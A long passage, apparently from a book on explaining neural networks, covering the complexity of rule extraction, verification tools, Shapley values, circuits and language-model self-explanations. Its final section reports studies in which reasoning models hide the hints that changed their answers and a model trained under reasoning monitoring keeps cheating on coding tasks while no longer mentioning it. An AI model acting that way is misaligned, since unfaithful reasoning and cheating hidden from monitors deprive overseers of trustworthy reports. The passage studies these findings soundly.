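The first results of this kind are from Golea (1996), in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*. In many cases, extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard. Extracting them directly from the data is also NP-hard, so the difficulty doesn't come from the network alone.

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that checking whether a given rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. The proof starts from 3SAT, a logic puzzle consisting of a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". The question is whether we can set each variable to true or false so that every clause has at least one correct alternative. Wurm shows how to convert any such puzzle into a network.

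1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1.
2. For each variable x, one hidden unit stands for "x is true" and outputs 2x − 1, and another stands for "x is false" and outputs 1 − 2x. Both are cut off below 0 and above 1, so at most one of them is above 0.
3. Each clause gets a unit that adds up its three alternatives and is cut off at 1.
4. If there are q clauses, the output is the sum of the clause units minus (q − 1), or 0 if that is negative. It reaches 1 only if every clause unit is at 1.

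The cut-offs take a few extra ReLUs. Suppose the rule is "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". If the puzzle has a solution, entering it with 1 for true and 0 for false makes the output 1, so the rule fails. Conversely, if some input makes the output 1, every clause has at least one alternative above 0. Making all those alternatives correct solves the puzzle, and they can't conflict, because "x is true" and "x is false" are never both above 0. The rule therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Since the network is not much larger than the puzzle, a quick way to check rules would also quickly settle every such puzzle.

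The other half of the proof shows that checking a rule is no harder than this. If we are told which units are on in a counterexample and which of the rule's conditions it meets, the remaining constraints are linear, so a computer can quickly find out whether a matching input exists. EC-DT relies on the same fact. The difficulty is the number of on-off patterns to try, which exceeds a billion for 30 units.

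A more expressive rule language does not remove this difficulty. Wurm's result covers plain, oblique and M-of-N rules, as well as monotonicity rules such as "someone with more merits, and otherwise the same answers, never does worse". We can check a monotonicity rule by placing two copies of the network side by side, giving each a different applicant, and looking for a pair that breaks the rule.

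In 1995, Thrun used validity interval analysis to prove rules about trained networks. Wurm overlooks this work when he writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had attempted to verify extracted rules before. Thrun's method is consistent with the hardness result because it sometimes fails to prove true rules.

### Contradictions and gaps in a rule set

Rules can also conflict or leave inputs uncovered. Wurm calls a set of rules consistent if some network could obey all of them, and exhaustive if they leave no more than one possible output for each input. Checking whether a set of rules has either property is co-NP-hard. For example, suppose one rule is "refuse everybody" and another is "approve anyone whose answers solve this puzzle". These rules are consistent only if the puzzle has no solution.

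That argument depends on a rule whose condition contains an entire puzzle. Extracted rules usually just join a few conditions with "and". With such rules, we can test consistency for yes/no decisions by comparing the rules in pairs. Two rules with different conclusions conflict unless one requires something that the other excludes. A thousand rules make about half a million pairs, which a computer can compare almost instantly. Gaps are still hard to find, even with such simple rules, because the only input that no rule covers may be one combination out of billions.

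Both questions are easy for monotonicity rules, but only because these rules are always consistent and never exhaustive. A network that refuses everybody obeys every rule of this kind, and so does one that approves everybody.

Wurm also found that if a ReLU network's numerical output varies at all, no finite set of plain, oblique or M-of-N rules can determine it completely, because someone could always alter the network slightly in some region without breaking any of the rules. NN2Rules avoids this limit by reproducing only yes/no decisions, and EC-DT does so by ending each path with a formula for the output instead of a range of values. So a lender could get exact rules for which applicants its network approves, but not a list of rules like "if these facts hold, the score is 0.73" that covered every possible score.

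### Checking rules on real networks

These results concern the hardest networks of a given size, and Wurm's networks were built to be hard. A trained network may be much easier. We can check any rule for the loan network in at most 32 runs, and programs for puzzles like 3SAT can often solve very large ones in practice. To find out whether a particular rule can be proved for a particular network, we have to try.

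The tool described in *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) runs a large set of examples through a network, records the activations in one of the later layers, and trains a decision tree to predict the output from them. Each path through the tree that leads to a single answer becomes a proposed rule, such as "if these units are on and those are off, the network answers 2". The tool then passes the rule with the most supporting examples to Marabou, a program that searches for counterexamples and can prove that there are none.

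Their demonstration uses a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It has two layers that scan the image, followed by layers of 32 and 10 units. A rule for the digit 5, which covered 4,332 training images, took 15 seconds to prove. A rule for the digit 2, stated in terms of the 32 units, was only partly proved. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the remaining three.

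The successful proof is less impressive than it sounds. The rule for 5 is about the layer of ten units, which appears to be the output layer, with one unit per digit. It already requires a score above 2,202.6 for 5 and lower scores for every other digit except 9, so only the comparison with 9 needed any real proof. The rule also doesn't explain why the score for 5 is high.

The proof also covers only images in which each pixel stays between its lowest and highest values among the supporting training images. The tool restricts the activations in the same way. If the proof fails, the tool narrows these limits, and in the last step it fixes the input to a single image, for which the proof always succeeds. A proof can therefore cover anything from a large family of images to just one, so a user has to check which region it covers.

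Gopinath and colleagues also applied the tool to CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, to find rules for when it correctly distinguishes cars from trucks. Each image produced 263,168 activations, and extracting rules from them took 81 seconds. They tested these rules on further images but did not prove them. A six-condition rule for correct answers was right about every training image it covered but only 67.0% of the test images. The published figures imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test images correctly, or 67.1%, so the rule was no better than assuming that CLIP is always right. Gopinath and colleagues see potential in these rules, but with so many activations and only a few hundred images, a decision tree can easily find a coincidental pattern.

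### Guaranteed reasons for one output

A refused applicant needs only her own decision explained, which can take much less computation than extracting the whole policy. EC-DT can run her application through the network, note which hidden units are on, and write out only that path. In the experiments this took 0.0035 seconds on average, less than Anchors took. The resulting rule is exact but not short. For our applicant, it would read as follows.

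> Refuse if 4a + 4b + 4c + d > 7, and 5d − 3e > 4, and 4a + 4b + 4c − 49d + 30e + 33 ≤ 0.

The rule is true, but it covers only four of the eight kinds of applicant who have a debt and no guarantor, because the first condition requires at least two merits. It also wrongly makes her job and savings look like part of the reason for the refusal.

Gopinath and colleagues describe a way to remove such facts. It starts with all the facts about the input, drops one at a time, and asks a solver whether the remaining facts still guarantee the result. If they do, the fact stays out. If not, it goes back in. (In their tool, the result is a rule about an inner layer, from which the output follows.)

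| Fact dropped | Facts left | Refusal still certain? | |
|---|---|---|---|
| has a job | savings, no repaid loan, debt, no guarantor | yes | leave out |
| has savings | no repaid loan, debt, no guarantor | yes | leave out |
| no repaid loan | debt, no guarantor | yes | leave out |
| has a debt | no guarantor | no | put back |
| no guarantor | debt | no | put back |

After five checks, the reason is "a debt and no guarantor". It holds for every possible applicant who meets both conditions, whereas an anchor may have exceptions.

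The method guarantees that no remaining fact can be dropped, but not that the reason is the shortest or the only one. For an applicant with three merits and no debt, the order in which we try dropping the merits determines which two stay in the reason. Each check is also an instance of the problem that Wurm proved hard. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, the reason would be a list of pixels, and finding it would take more than three hours if each check took 15 seconds.

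### Repairing a short rule with counterexamples

A solver can also help to find a short rule for the entire network. We could learn a simple rule from examples, use the solver to find an input on which the rule disagrees with the network, add that input to the examples, and learn again. For the loan network, this might take three rounds.

| Proposed rule: approve if at least two of a, b and c hold... | Counterexample |
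|---|---|
| (no exception) | job, savings, debt, no guarantor |
| ...unless d holds | job, savings, debt, guarantor |
| ...unless d holds without e | none |

The process ends with a rule that is both exact and short because the policy can be stated briefly in this vocabulary. Otherwise, the rule would keep growing. With plain rules for ten-input parity, it would grow until it listed all 512 cases. With a larger network, the solver could also fail long before that, leaving a rule that had been neither proved nor refuted.

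We can therefore usually find a short rule quickly if we accept that it will sometimes disagree with the network, as C5's trees did on about 15% of the particle-physics examples. Exact rules are quick to find for networks with a dozen or so hidden units, or for one input at a time, but they may be long. Rules can be both exact and short only if the network's decisions follow a simple pattern and the rules use a vocabulary that suits it. Even then, finding and proving them may take impractically long.

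Restricting the inputs can make all three possible. At the branch that requires debtors to find a guarantor before they apply, the rule "approve if at least two of a, b and c hold" agrees with the network on all 24 kinds of applicant the branch sees. The lender could display that rule there, but would have to remove it if the branch began to accept applications from debtors without guarantors.

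## When is another kind of explanation better than extracted rules?

A lender that cannot find a short, exact rule for its network could instead replace the network with a model that people can read, score how much each fact contributed to a decision, or study what the hidden units compute. If the network is a language model, the lender could also ask it for its reasons. These options provide different kinds of information, and none of them always provides what the refused applicant wants to know.

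### Replacing the network with a readable model

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, people should use models whose workings they can read, such as a short list of rules learned directly from data. To see why such a model made a decision, people can follow its actual calculation.

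Rudin argues that if a surrogate model agrees with the network on 90% of inputs, its explanations are wrong for the other 10%, and readers cannot trust any of them because they cannot tell which are wrong. If the surrogate always agrees, the network is unnecessary because its owner could use the surrogate alone.

The first half is strongest for cases the network has not yet decided. Once the network has decided a case, the lender can compare its output with the surrogate's and discard the surrogate if they disagree. The shorter rule, for example, disagrees with the network about our refused applicant.

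Even when the outputs agree, the surrogate may rely on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS and accused the program of depending on race. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history, so a surrogate could rely on race even if COMPAS never did.

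The loan network supports the second half of the dilemma, since the lender could adopt the exact rule and switch the network off. The lender would still need the rule to explain the refusals it had already sent. But the dilemma assumes that an explanation has to describe the whole network. The reason "a debt and no guarantor" is true of all eight kinds of applicant it covers, so it never contradicts the network, but it could not replace the network because it doesn't cover the other 24.

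### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or debt.

Her main example is a list of rules from CORELS, an algorithm that minimises the share of training cases the list gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS produced three rules for data from Broward County, Florida, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

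The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of those facts, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

This comparison is weak evidence about networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is closer to our lender's problem. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but according to Rudin, readable models performed just as well.

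Other results favour networks. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments on heart disease, C4.5's tree was far less accurate than the network. Rudin would blame C4.5, which chooses one test at a time and can miss a better tree. She may be right, but someone still has to find the better tree, and one way is to extract it from a network.

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect readable models to exist. Limited data often allow many different models that are about equally accurate. The larger this collection, which she calls a Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a readable model. This is a conjecture about typical data, and it can fail. If the data contain all 1,024 cases of ten-input parity, the only model without errors is parity itself, which needs 512 plain rules.

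### Images, text and networks already in use

Rules about single pixels would be unreadable, so Rudin recommends a different kind of readable model for images. Chen, Li and colleagues gave image networks a layer that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. The network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training photographs.

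These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. The comparisons are faithful explanations because they are part of the calculation. But other layers still compute the similarity, and a reader has to guess whether it depended on colour, shape or something else. Rudin does not offer a comparable replacement for models that write text.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that readable models are approximations too, because they simplify the world just as a surrogate simplifies a network. That is true, but a refused applicant can still see the real reason for a readable model's decision, even if the model simplifies the world so badly that the refusal is wrong. A surrogate that simplifies the network badly may give her a false reason.

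*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues on more practical grounds that doctors rely on colleagues whose explanations do not match the mental steps behind their judgements, and that an approximate explanation can still help a doctor predict what a system will do. This is a good argument for a doctor who has other evidence about the patient, but it is weaker for a lender, which the law requires to explain the principles it actually applied.

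The simplest reply to Rudin is that owners of existing systems can only add explanations afterwards, as *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out. An auditor who wants to know why a lender refused people last year cannot find out from a readable model trained this year. Rudin's advice is therefore best for new systems with meaningful inputs, while extracted rules remain useful for investigating old ones.

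### Networks that are also formulas

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, tries to train networks that people can read exactly as logical formulas. Łukasiewicz logic allows any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). "Not x" is 1 − x. "x or y" is x + y, capped at 1, and "x and y" is x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative. A unit can compute these exactly if its weights are all −1, 0 or 1, its bias is the right whole number, and its activation function raises sums below 0 to 0 and lowers sums above 1 to 1.

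A unit with the sum d − e, for example, computes "debt and no guarantor". If a, b and c are yes/no facts, a unit with the sum a + b + c − 1 computes "at least two of a, b and c". A plain "and" would need a bias of −2 and a plain "or" a bias of 0, so the logic can express this unit only with a longer formula.

Ordinary training produces fractional weights, so Leandro compared three ways of pushing them to whole numbers, with ten trials each on six datasets. According to the paper, only one method gave a formula without any approximation, and only on MONK-3, an artificial task of classifying robots by six attributes. The formula, "neither body_shape nor jacket_colour", classified 97.2% of the test cases correctly, but the method averaged 71.4% over all ten trials.

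Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8% to noise in the data, but the formula is more likely incomplete. The rule behind MONK-3 accepts robots whose jacket is not blue and whose body is not octagonal, as well as robots with a green jacket and a sword. Leandro's formula does not specify which colour or shape, but it seems to cover only the first group. That would miss 12 of the 432 possible robots, or 2.8%. The network seems to have missed a clause, and we can notice this only because the formula is so short.

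Leandro also presents a formula for heart disease that uses five facts and classified 85.0% of test patients correctly. That result conflicts with the paper's summary, which reports 60.0% accuracy for the same method in each of ten trials. Average accuracies across all methods and datasets ranged from 47% to 71%, so a lender would probably lose a lot of accuracy by switching to such a network.

These formulas can also mislead readers. In Łukasiewicz logic, if three statements each have a truth value of 0.65, joining them with "and" gives 0, because 0.65 × 3 − 2 is negative. A doctor who reads "and" in the everyday sense would not expect three mostly true statements to be completely false together.

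### A score for each fact

Unlike extracted rules, feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to one output. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME alters the input in many ways, records the network's outputs, and fits a weighted sum that imitates the network near that input. SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory.

To compute Shapley values for a loan decision, we start with all the applicant's facts hidden and reveal them one at a time. While a fact is hidden, we average the network's output over its possible values. A fact's Shapley value is the average change in the output when we reveal it, across every order in which the facts can be revealed. If all 32 kinds of applicant are equally common, the output starts at 12/32, or 0.375, and ends at 0 for a refusal or 1 for an approval.

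Both applicants in this table have a job and savings but no repaid loan.

| Fact | Applicant with a debt and no guarantor (refused) | Applicant with no debt and a guarantor (approved) |
|---|---|---|
| job | +0.123 | +0.310 |
| savings | +0.123 | +0.310 |
| no repaid loan | −0.085 | −0.148 |
| debt or its absence | −0.268 | +0.076 |
| guarantor or the lack of one | −0.268 | +0.076 |
| total (before rounding) | −0.375 | +0.625 |

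The scores for our refused applicant correctly give the most weight to her debt and her missing guarantor. Unlike the scores, a rule shows that these two facts together were enough for a refusal, and that changing either one would have led to an approval.

The scores for the approved applicant are misleading. The approval has two exact reasons, "a job, savings and no debt" and "a job, savings and a guarantor". Neither includes the lack of a repaid loan, yet its score is almost twice the size of the scores for having no debt and for having a guarantor.

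Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, document this failure using a small decision tree with four yes/no inputs. In the case they examine, the only exact reason uses three of the inputs, but Shapley values can rank the fourth above inputs that matter. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen with any number of yes/no inputs. According to *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Shapley values can also err in the reverse direction, giving a score of zero to a fact that belongs to an exact reason.

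These results hold for exactly computed Shapley values, so better approximations would not help. The scores are still correct as averages over hypothetical states of knowledge. For example, while the approved applicant's job or savings are unknown, learning that she has no repaid loan does lower her average chance of approval. But it is a mistake to read these averages as a ranking of reasons.

We can also use exact reasons to work out what would change a decision. The smallest changes that would have led to the approved applicant being refused were losing her job, losing her savings, or having a debt and no guarantor. Marques-Silva and Huang explain that every exact reason includes at least one fact from each of these changes. A complete list of reasons therefore lets us work out all the smallest changes, and vice versa.

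### How faithful are the scores?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers measure the faithfulness of scores with several tests that are not equivalent. One checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. Shapley values, including the misleading ones above, pass this test by definition. Another, called sufficiency, keeps only the inputs with the largest scores and checks how much the output changes.

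The sufficiency test does detect the error in our example. The three facts with the largest scores for the approved applicant are her job, her savings and her lack of a repaid loan. If we keep only these facts and average over the other two, the output is 0.75, compared with 1 if we keep her job, savings and guarantor instead.

Recent evaluations suggest that faithfulness depends heavily on the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on several models for each task, using a rank correlation that is about 0 for random scores. SHAP reached 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for California house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 for wine quality. The wine data consist of 11 chemical measurements that vary together, which makes their effects harder to separate.

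*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) scored the importance of individual words in 100 texts for a model with under a billion parameters. LIME and two versions of SHAP were more faithful than both random scores and a method that removes one word at a time. The second result makes sense if words interact. For our approved applicant, removing one fact at a time would suggest that neither the guarantor nor the absence of debt mattered, because either is enough on its own. On a medical triage task, LIME did best when the test removed the most important words, but a version of SHAP did best when the test kept only those words.

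Scores are better than rules when many facts contribute separately. If a lender used a scorecard with 20 equally weighted facts, the points would explain its policy completely, but describing the same policy in plain rules could take as many as 184,756 rules. Rules are better when facts matter only in combination, as a debt and a missing guarantor do, or when someone needs to know which facts guarantee the result.

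### Features and circuits in language models

An engineer may want to know how a network computes its output, but rules that connect inputs directly to outputs cannot show that. Most recent work on this question concerns large language models. These models alternate attention layers, which combine information from different places in a text, with feedforward blocks, which process each place separately. Most units in the feedforward blocks do not stand for single concepts, which was also the problem with Hinton's family-tree network.

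Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are patterns of activity that ideally each represent one concept. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity by adding up a few patterns from a large dictionary. A *circuit* is a map of how features influence each other on the way to an output.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by approximating its feedforward blocks with features that were easier to interpret. When the model was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and then promoted "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible name for a unit, because the researchers changed a step in the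 computation and predicted the result. But their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Attribution remains difficult even when it is applied to features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the SHAP scores of 116 features with the effects of altering those features inside a model. The size of a score correlated only moderately with the size of the effect, at 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a feedforward one. The sign of a score did not reliably show the direction of the effect, so a score might correctly show that a debt matters but be wrong about whether it helps or hurts the applicant.

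Even a perfect circuit would describe only the network. Oh and Jin (2026) stress this point in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* for researchers who study networks to learn about nature. Accurate predictions show that a model matches the outcomes, and a faithful explanation matches the model, but neither shows that nature produces those outcomes by the same process. Oh and Jin say an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, but the hypothesis needs support from outside the model. Verleysen's objection about the tides therefore applies to circuits as much as to rules.

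### Rules over learned features

Rules and features can also be combined. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from the attention layers of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Each attention layer contains several heads. For every word, a head assigns attention weights to that word and the words before it, and these weights add up to 1.

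Friedman and colleagues describe a feature in a head's output using pairs of input features, one at an earlier word and one at the current word. Each pair has two scores. The attention score measures how strongly the current word attends to the earlier one, and the value score measures whether information from the earlier word raises or lowers the output feature. If both scores are positive, the pair gives a rule such as "the feature is active at 'then' if 'If' came earlier".

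The input dictionary has 24,576 features, which makes about 604 million possible pairs. The method first picks the 100 earlier-word features with the highest value scores, then, for each one, finds the 100 current-word features that attend to it most strongly. It ranks these 10,000 pairs, either by multiplying their two scores or by estimating how much each pair affects the output feature on a small set of examples. The best pairs, joined by "or", form the rule.

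The rules for some features also need exceptions. One feature was active at the "com" in web addresses, where "://" had a value score of 0.119 and an attention score of 0.079. But "twitter" had a higher attention score (0.097) and a slightly negative value score (−0.007), so the rule is "active at 'com' after '://', unless 'twitter' appears". People usually interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, and they would be unlikely to find this exception that way.

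The researchers checked such exceptions in the first layer by adding one to four copies of the distracting word to the start of passages. The feature's activity fell as they added more copies. They also found features that depended on how often a word occurred, such as one that was more active when "games" appeared several times.

About 100 pairs were enough to describe most features well, though the rules were less accurate in later layers. The tests compared the passages that activated a feature most strongly with passages that did not activate it at all, which leaves out the borderline cases, where a rule is most likely to fail. The paper is also inconsistent about the share of features that need exceptions, which it gives as over a quarter, over a third and a majority.

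Even good rules would be hard to use as an explanation of the whole model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the researchers learned 2,048 features for each, or about 295,000. At 100 pairs per feature, the rules would contain almost 30 million pairs and still wouldn't cover the feedforward blocks. Nobody could read that many, but an engineer investigating one suspicious feature could read its 100 pairs. Friedman and colleagues mention a complementary method by Kamath and colleagues (2025), which traces attention for a single prompt instead of describing a head's general behaviour.

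### Asking the model for its reasons

Older feedforward classifiers could not explain their decisions in words because they output only a category or a number. A language model can reject a loan application and add that the applicant has a debt and no guarantor. This explanation is quick to produce, and the applicant can ask follow-up questions. But it is also an output of the network, which may have produced it without using the facts that determined the decision.

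Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, so someone reading the reasoning would usually not have learned that the hint had changed the answer.

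Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers with the circuit it used. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit. When they asked how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That explanation was plausible, because the texts that language models learn from usually explain addition this way, but it was not faithful to the model's computation.

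Models seem to have some access to their own activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted patterns for particular concepts into a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best at this, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. A lender could hardly use explanations this unreliable to justify refusing a loan.

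Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but mostly stopped writing about it. If developers train newer models this way, results from 2025 models may overstate how informative the newer models' reasoning is.

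A lender can test such an explanation by treating it as an extracted rule. If a language model refuses an applicant and gives her debt and lack of a guarantor as the reasons, the lender can vary her other answers to check that the model still refuses her, then add a guarantor to see whether the decision changes. The lender should also vary facts that the explanation does not mention, such as her country of birth. Chen and colleagues found the missing hints by the same method, changing one thing and comparing the answers.

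The original claim therefore needs rewording for language models. Tickle and colleagues complained in 1997 that networks lacked an explanation people could understand. That is still true of the loan network. A language model can produce such an explanation on request, but it lacks a reliable connection between the explanation and its computation. MYCIN had this connection because it built its replies from a record of the rules it had used.
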